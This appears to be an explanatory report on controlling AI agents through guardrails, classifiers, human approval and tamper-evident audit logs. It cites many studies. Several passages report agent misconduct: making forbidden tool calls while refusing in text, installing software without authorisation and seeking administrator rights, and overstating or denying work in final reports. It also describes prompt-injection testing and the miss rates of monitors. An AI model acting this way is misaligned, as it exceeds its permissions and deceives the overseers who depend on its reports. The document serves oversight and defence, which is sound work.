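The first was a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had succeeded and held back another. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The revised classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but the improvement on the held-back attacks is better evidence because the 7% includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the changes. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in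 ordinary use. In its study with 1,053 human testers, which the next section covers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Auto mode explains little of this result, because the models resisted nearly all attacks without it. With auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

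The rival product in the same test offers better evidence of what a guardrail can add. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. Turning on Codex's automated review cut that to 5.83%, a drop of roughly two-thirds. These figures may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published them. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections each company builds into its own connection.

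### What fixed rules can settle

Every guardrail described so far depends on a language model's judgement. Hong and colleagues use the term symbolic guardrails for checks written in ordinary code, which can guarantee that an action never happens. The share of requirements that such checks could enforce, 74% overall, varied with the job:

| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
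| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

Of these 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without these checks. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. A better model reduced the violation rate in the airline test from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, but that is still far too high for a business that must never break the rule. With the rules in code, violations fell to zero, which was guaranteed because the same code defined a violation and prevented it.

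The guardrails did not lower task success in any of the tests, although many engineers expect strict rules to get in an agent's way. In the in-car test, success rose from 59% to 72%. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message that identifies the rule it broke, so it can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. The restrictions in the previous section did lower success, but they blocked general resources such as the internet and usually gave no explanation.

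Rules enforced in code also work when an agent says one thing and does another. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in regulated fields such as finance and employment. Every model sometimes refused a request in its written reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway. A guardrail that reads only the reply would miss those calls. Enforcing the rules in software reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. A company should not expect enforcement to teach an agent to stop trying, so any gap in the rules will remain open to repeated attempts.

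Fixed rules cannot settle what an ambiguous request means, which is the main objection to them. Hong and colleagues accept this, and they also could not turn rules about tone, invented facts or some set procedures into code. They found that precise, general rules existed only for agents with a narrow job. An airline agent has a short list of tools and a policy manual, whereas a coding agent can run almost any command, and nobody can list in advance every code branch a developer might want to keep.

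Yang and colleagues' study suggests that much of this ambiguity comes from the request and can be removed by making the request clearer. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions it recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, a limit nobody had told the agent or the guardrail about. The answer key evidently included limits that the requests did not state, although Ji and colleagues had described it as a mechanical application of each request's wording. Part of the high miss rate on AmPermBench is therefore due to these unstated limits.

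The researchers next added one sentence to each request to state its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the test environment that belonged to a named person and a named component. They ran each product's check on the same recorded actions with and without the sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, falling to 8% | 42%, falling to 2% |
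| Codex | 92%, falling to 20–26% | 10%, falling to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, falling to 20% | 29%, falling to 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which stricter tuning cannot achieve. The agents improved even more than the checks. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Real users will not do as well, because they have to think of a restriction before they can state it, while Yang and colleagues took complete and correct sentences from the answer key. A company can state some restrictions once, in a standing policy, and have the agent ask when the scope is unclear, although the study did not measure how often an agent would need to ask.

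Some errors remained even with the scope stated, partly because the classifier's input can omit who owns a job. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, and the owner may appear only in the result of an earlier search, which Claude Code's classifier does not receive. In a shared test of nine models, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut it to 2%. Tool results did not help when the scope was not stated. A designer who wants the classifier to recognise ownership must therefore supply the owner's identity without also supplying text that an outsider may have written.

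Codex's check had a different weakness. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. It allowed 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

Ordinary software could avoid both problems by enforcing fixed rules. A person or a model still has to work out what the user meant. But once they have decided that an agent may delete only Alex's files in the test environment, the storage system can enforce that without interpretation, because it records who owns each file and can block any other deletion.

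### Guardrails that correct the agent

Most of this evidence comes from coding, but *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 office tasks in areas such as customer service, email, scheduling and finance. About a third included a complication, such as incomplete data, an error message or a prompt injection. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents.

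Their guardrail checks whether each proposed tool call has wrong or missing details, skips a necessary step, or serves no purpose. If it finds a fault, it sends the agent an explanation and allows up to two more attempts before it blocks the call and alerts a person. The paper describes these checks as rule-based, but a language model carries them out, so they don't provide the kind of guarantee that Hong and colleagues want.

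Without the guardrail, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 tasks correctly and failed 151. With it, the agent succeeded on 30 of the tasks it had failed and failed only two that it had completed. Overall success rose from 74% to 79%, but the agent still failed four-fifths of the tasks it had originally failed.

Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, so these figures are not miss rates for harmful actions. The agent's most common mistake was to skip a step, such as booking a meeting without first checking for conflicts. Skipping a step can still hurt a business. An invoice agent that pays without checking for a duplicate has done nothing forbidden, so a guardrail that only looks for dangerous commands would approve the payment.

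Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less reliable than using the guardrail, which improved all six models' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. The instructions raised the weakest model's score by 5.5 points but barely changed the scores of the strongest models, and they slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

Some actions cause harm only several steps later. Predictive guardrails try to prevent this harm by having a model forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could choose to consult a forecast, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on one.

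Optional forecasts made little consistent difference. On digital office work, they lowered the safety scores of two models and raised those of two others. The compulsory check raised all four scores, by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score rose from 64 to 75, but its task-completion score fell from 86 to 77. With the check, the models also processed more than six times as much text, which would raise a company's bill. In simulated household tasks, the compulsory check reduced the share of tasks completed safely for three of the four models.

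One reason is that the forecasts were often poor. Several models detected far fewer risks when the danger lay more than one step ahead, which is where a predictive guardrail is supposed to be most useful. Their overall accuracy still looked respectable because most actions are harmless, so a model can score well by predicting that nothing will go wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by replacing the forecasts for one model with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, the model scored 90 for safety and only 14 for completion. An agent that finishes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule, so a vendor's safety score is of little use to a company without the completion score from the same test.

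## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

Many companies have a person approve an agent's actions because automated checks miss some harmful ones, and some laws require human oversight of high-risk systems. Anthropic built auto mode partly because Claude Code's users had stopped paying close attention to approval requests. This is known as approval fatigue, and it happens when a person must approve many requests that are mostly harmless. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because people also approve dangerous requests before it sets in.

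### Four points at which a person can review

A person can review an invoice agent's work before each action, before the whole task, after the task, or by checking a sample later.

| Type of review | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A wrong payment, before the money leaves | Harm spread over several steps that look harmless one by one |
| Approval of a plan | A misunderstood task, before work starts | A wrong account number entered later |
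| Review of finished work | An error in a draft, before anyone relies on it | Effects that have already happened, such as a sent email |
| Sampling after the event | Further cases of a common mistake | The first case, and most rare mistakes |

Approval only works if it comes before the effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made after an irreversible step "notification rather than control". It also points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later tool call. People who approve plans may overlook this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Some treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, in the words of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi,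 2026).

People can also make a plan worse by editing it, as happened on some tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). Involving people while the agent carried out the plan significantly improved results on only one task, where they could correct the agent's choice of travel itinerary.

For a long task, a few checkpoints along the way may work better than a single review at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents under both arrangements. Checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.5%, because people caught errors before the agent built on them, and 39 of the 48 people preferred having checkpoints. The study didn't measure how much harm the checkpoints prevented.

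Sampling is cheap but slow to reveal a problem. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and an employee checks 40 at random. The chance that the day's sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

Over five days the chance rises to 87%, so the company will probably discover the fault within a week. By then the agent will have made about 100 errors.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

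In the largest test of action-by-action approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a separate test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

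The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the tester and auto mode disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode stopped alone.

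Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of that drop, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable.

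### Approvals and bypasses in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if only 20 in 10,000 were harmful. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' 39% rejection rate for plans. Users evidently read plans, but they may reject one because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

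Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed the checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users may run the agent with no check at all.

Anthropic also compared real manual and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode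 sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they do not show which mode is safer overall. Anthropic did not publish how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions per 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode. Those working on production systems may have preferred manual approval, which would make serious harm more common in manual sessions regardless of how well users reviewed each action.

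The experiment with testers is stronger evidence because both checks were tested on the same commands. But Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers also had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. The 13.6% catch rate may therefore not hold for a company's own reviewers.

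### What independent studies found

Reviewers did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds each.

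Several differences could explain the gap between this result and Anthropic's. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and more than a third of them were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved extra actions because they liked them. For example, 88% approved a phone call to confirm the flight. The two studies therefore don't show how often people catch unwanted actions in general, but in both, people approved a large share of them.

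For a second group in Yan's experiment, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People still blocked only 53.9% of those seven. Seeing fewer requests saved them a little time but did not make them better at refusing.

People may not review an agent's actions more carefully when more is at stake. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. For six of seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers did. Developers who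 knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). Heavy users may hear of more problems, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Because these are people's own accounts, they may understate how often people approve requests carelessly.

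People who review finished work can also miss flaws, because plausible work looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden flaw. The code passed the supplied checks, but participants had been told that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden flaws. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is sound.

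### Why people defer to a system that is usually right

Research on cockpits and other automated systems predicted much of this. Mitchell and colleagues review that research and apply it to agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when it needs help. An accounts clerk who has spent a year only approving an agent's entries may no longer notice an odd one.

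Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 participants completed some web tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing others, on sites designed to manipulate visitors. For 14 of the 16 manipulative designs, participants avoided the manipulation at least as often when supervising as when working alone. They avoided harmful default settings, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data, 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. But supervisors focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They almost always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, which is a reason to save such requests for decisions that matter.

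### How much can one person review?

If a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time jobs. Reviewing only the riskiest 2%, or 40 requests, would take 20 minutes at the same pace. The company could instead spend five minutes on each of those 40, which would take three hours and 20 minutes.

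The saving depends on sorting the requests correctly. If the sorting sends a share *s* of the harmful requests to the reviewer, and the reviewer refuses a share *d* of those, the share stopped is

*s* × *d*.

With *s* at 80% and *d* at 60%, review stops 48% of the harmful requests. If the sorting finds only 30% of them, even a perfect reviewer can't stop more than 30%. The 98% of requests that aren't sent to a reviewer therefore need an automated guardrail or an enforced limit, and the company should check a random sample of them to find out what the sorting missed.

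Sending more requests to a person can even reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, *C*, and then tires. After *n* requests, the share caught is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 50, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 75th request and a fifth from the 90th onward. Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the guardrail sent all of them to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent only the riskiest 72%, because the reviewer was fresher. The result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan did not fit to real people, so it supports the idea of a limit, but a company can't use it to find its own limit.

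### What makes a review useful

With fewer requests, a reviewer has more time for each, but Yan's second group shows that this isn't enough. The request also has to show what will change, where, and whether anyone can undo it. An accounts clerk can judge "Overwrite 1,240 supplier records in the live accounting system, with no undo" far more easily than "Run the supplier sync with the force option." Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven action types, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Inspecting the comparison may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to inspect it.

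Reviewers need time and knowledge of the work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into the repair. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the flaws and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company should therefore choose a payments reviewer for knowledge of payments rather than familiarity with the agent.

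A reviewer must also be able to say no. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, this requires that the reviewer can inspect the evidence, change or reject the plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. An employee whose manager complains about every delay has little real authority, even if the software allows all of this. Salerno and colleagues add that software should distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a file with one command may try another.

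Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skill at the underlying work. They draw on research into older forms of automation and do not test these proposals on people supervising agents.

A company can plant test cases to find out whether its reviewers catch anything. To do this safely, it can follow Anthropic's experiment by changing the text of an occasional request and making sure that approving it does nothing. It needs enough cases for a precise estimate. If reviewers refuse 30 of 50 planted requests, the best estimate of the refusal rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The company should report results by type of action and time of day, because an average may not show that a reviewer catches wrong amounts but never wrong recipients.

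Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of one reminder fades quickly.

### Automatic, reviewed and forbidden actions

People can review only a few actions well, so a company has to decide in advance which ones they will see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises choosing which actions need a human decision by their risk, reversibility and sensitivity, on the grounds that approving every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logs and later checks may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview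 or explicit approval. It says a company should always specify the kind of oversight for payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages.

For the invoice agent, a company might sort actions as follows.

| Class | Actions | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Read invoices, look up suppliers, draft entries, pay known suppliers up to $1,000 | Spending caps, guardrail and random sampling |
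| Reviewed | Add a supplier, change bank details, send a message outside the company | Approval by a named employee |
| Forbidden | Pay more than $1,000, delete accounting records, change its own permissions | A limit enforced by the software |

An action's class often depends on its destination or amount as well as its type. Salerno and colleagues give the example of GitHub's coding agent, which can save changes to its own branch of a project but cannot save them directly to the main version.

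Anthropic also forbids the classifier in auto mode from approving any action that sends code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule still depends on a model's judgement and is not an enforced limit.

Employees disagree about what they would let an agent do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant an agent administrator rights, but only 23.4% said the same about deletion. If a company leaves the choice to each employee, agents' permissions will vary from one employee to the next.

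Written rules help only if they decide in advance what an agent may do. A third group in Yan's experiment set their own rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve every action, yet they felt just as much in control. Before requiring human review of a kind of action, a company should therefore estimate how many requests it will generate and who will have time to read them.

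Software can also sort actions wrongly. Yan tested a language model that classified tools from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share unnecessarily interrupted to 7%. A company can avoid some of these errors by having someone check each tool's classification once, before any agent uses the tool.

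*The Singapore Consensus* would let a company relax approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of reliability because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, people may keep approving out of fatigue. Sampled outcomes are better evidence if someone checks them against the original invoices. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its testers' poor results don't contradict that advice if such changes are rare enough for an expert to examine each one properly.

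## What records show who authorised an action and what it did?

Months after an agent makes a payment, an auditor may ask who authorised it and what changed as a result. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that ordinary software logs typically record that a payment took place, but do not clearly link it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the agent got its authority. An audit trail is a protected record that links an action to the person, agent, permission and effect involved.

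### What an entry should contain

OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect: the person who started the work, the agent's identity, the task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds the exact version of the agent's software and keeps separate records of the action the model proposed and the command that ran, since the two may differ.

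An entry for the $400 stationery payment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 10482, 12 March, 10:02:14 |
| Initiating person | M. Silva, accounts clerk |
| Agent and version | Payables agent 3.2, under its own identity |
| Task | Pay the stationery supplier's March invoices |
| Context used | Invoice 8841; supplier record, version 8 |
| Tool call | Create payment of $400 for invoice 8841 |
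| Destination | Bank account ending 7731 |
| Policy decision | Allowed by payment policy 12: known supplier, under $1,000 |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | Accepted by the bank, reference B-20931 |

An audit record can easily omit the amount and destination of a payment. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the body that sets internet standards, lists seven things every audit record must contain. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the list includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still not show whom the agent paid.

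The audit trail should include the policy's version number so that an auditor doesn't judge a March payment by the rules in force in September. It should also include refused requests. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) argues that a log can prove what happened without proving that a control worked. For example, if an agent prepares a $75,000 payment, the record has to show that the required approval came before the payment instruction went out.

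Separate fields also make an audit trail easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic data for guardrail decisions, only 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were relevant, compared with all of the results from a search by field.

### Reconstructing a disputed payment

Suppose the stationery supplier complains in April that the $400 never arrived. The auditor starts with the bank statement, which the agent cannot alter, and finds that the money went to the account ending 7731. The supplier's real account ends in 2208.

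The payment entry shows that Silva asked the agent to pay the March invoices, that policy 12 let it pay a known supplier without approval, and that it used version 8 of the supplier record. The auditor looks up the entry that created version 8 and finds that the agent proposed new bank details on 9 March after reading an email. The entry identifies the email, and its sender's address differs from the supplier's by one letter. An employee, T. Reed, approved the change. The approval system kept the request as Reed saw it, with the old and new account numbers side by side.

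The payment therefore followed the rules, and the mistake was approving the new bank details three days earlier. If the payment entry had omitted the version of the supplier record, the auditor would have seen only a permitted payment to a known supplier. Even the full trail does not show why Reed approved the change. It shows whether Reed phoned the supplier first only if the company requires employees to log those calls.

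### Confirmations and shared accounts

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. To check this, the auditor first needs the exact policy, the period covered, the records that would settle the question, and the name of whoever writes each record.

For one email, the agent's log matches two separately kept records, the approval held by the company's authorisation server and the mail gateway's record of delivery. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server holds no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. Kasselman and colleagues say that an on-screen confirmation is not authorisation by itself and must be tied to a permission issued by the authorisation server. For the invoice agent,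 the accounting system should record Reed's approval of the specific supplier, account and amount.

A third email has no matching approval either, but the company has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this case undecidable, because the approval may have existed. The lost log is a failure of record-keeping and does not prove that anyone broke the policy.

The last email came from an account that people could also use, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it. Similarly, if the invoice agent used Silva's login, the accounting system would record that she made the payment, and she might be unable to show that she hadn't. The company also couldn't list the agent's other payments to see whether it had repeated the mistake. Giving the agent its own identity, as recommended earlier, avoids these problems.

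The record of who authorised an action can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that existing authorisation systems usually consider only the most recent caller. If the invoice agent hands the payment to a second agent, the log may identify the second agent but not Silva, so each agent has to pass on the whole chain of authorisation.

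### How a chain of fingerprints exposes later changes

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it undetected after a dispute begins. Tamper-evident logs address this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, so a change to an early entry changes every later fingerprint.

A toy version needs only arithmetic. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the payment amount, divide by 97 and keep the remainder.

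| Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the first payment is changed to $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0 + 400 | 12 | 27 |
| $250 | 120 + 250 | 79 | 35 |
| $90 | 790 + 90 | 7 | 52 |

If someone changes only the first amount, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 12. If they recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, the last fingerprint changes from 7 to 52, and anyone who wrote down the 7 can tell that something has changed.

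The toy fingerprint is easy to cheat because a payment of $497 also gives 12. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, calculates each fingerprint from the previous one, the entry's number and its contents. But an administrator who can rewrite the entire log can also recalculate every fingerprint, and an auditor can detect this only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. A company should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place the log's administrators cannot change.

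The outside copy can be simple. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that publishes fingerprints on a blockchain, but they say storage that can't be overwritten is enough for an internal audit. They see a use for a public blockchain when two organisations are in dispute and had not agreed in advance whose records to trust. Their full system added only about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

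A fingerprint proves that a record existed in a certain form and has not changed since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a fingerprint does not prove who wrote the record, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the contents are true. If the harness records a $4,000 payment as $400, the chain will preserve the false figure, and it will show no gap if the harness never records the payment.

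### Why the agent's log needs a second record

False and incomplete records can pass these checks. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness alone wrote the record in all of them. They then added a chain of fingerprints to one harness and made it falsify the record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

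Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls that the model had requested out of its records. When it rejected a reply, for example because the reply contained several calls, it saved neither the reply nor the rejection, and the resulting records looked complete.

Reading more carefully does not solve this. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and gave every record to three people. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The AI model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals.

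The effective check was a second record, kept outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. On a fresh set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a test environment, so the rates may differ in a business system.

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never establish that every payment had approval. Suppose the log shows two payments, both approved. An auditor who reads only that log cannot tell whether the agent also made a third, unapproved payment and did not record it.

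For the invoice agent, the bank statement can serve as the second record. The company should compare it with the agent's log in both directions. A payment on the statement with no log entry suggests an omission, and a logged payment missing from the statement suggests a failed payment or a false entry. Other actions need their own outside record, such as the mail gateway's list of messages sent.

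### An agent's report is not a record of its work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary, and many people read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logged tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. These omissions don't make a summary dishonest, since it has to leave things out, but nobody could reconstruct the work from it. The more an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than what it did.

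Agents' summaries also contain false or unsupported claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one such claim in 37%. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The user discovered this after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

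An agent may even deny something it did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which agents ran code that researchers had planted in their workspace. Only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem, and some of those said the code had not run, although separate file-system logs showed that it had.

Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that automatically compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. The detector relies on the log, so it cannot make up for missing entries.

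### Why a confession may not reveal the cause

After an incident, people often ask the agent why it acted, as PocketOS's founder did after the deletion of his database. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model produces its answer in a separate computation after the event. That computation may draw on whatever caused the action, or it may construct a plausible explanation from the transcript alone. Both can produce identical text, so reading more transcripts cannot show which occurred.

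An agent can also give different accounts of the same incident, so its accounts cannot replace the log of its commands. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real incident in which an agent installed software without authorisation and then sought administrator rights, which the system refused. Unprompted, the agent reported a technical failure caused by a missing component. In a later structured interview, it described the episode as a breach of policy. The paper recommends structured interviews for this reason, but the questions may have suggested the second answer.

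An apologetic explanation from a model is no better as evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* showed six models the correct answers and then asked them to explain their judgements. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and began 108 of its 114 by thanking the user. Based on all 603 explanations, the paper concludes that such accounts are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

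Reasoning written before an answer can also mislead. In one *Project Ariadne* (2026) test, researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer barely changed, so the written reasoning had evidently not determined it. This is a single example on a topic where the model had already learned the expected answer, and reasoning may affect answers more in unfamiliar tasks.

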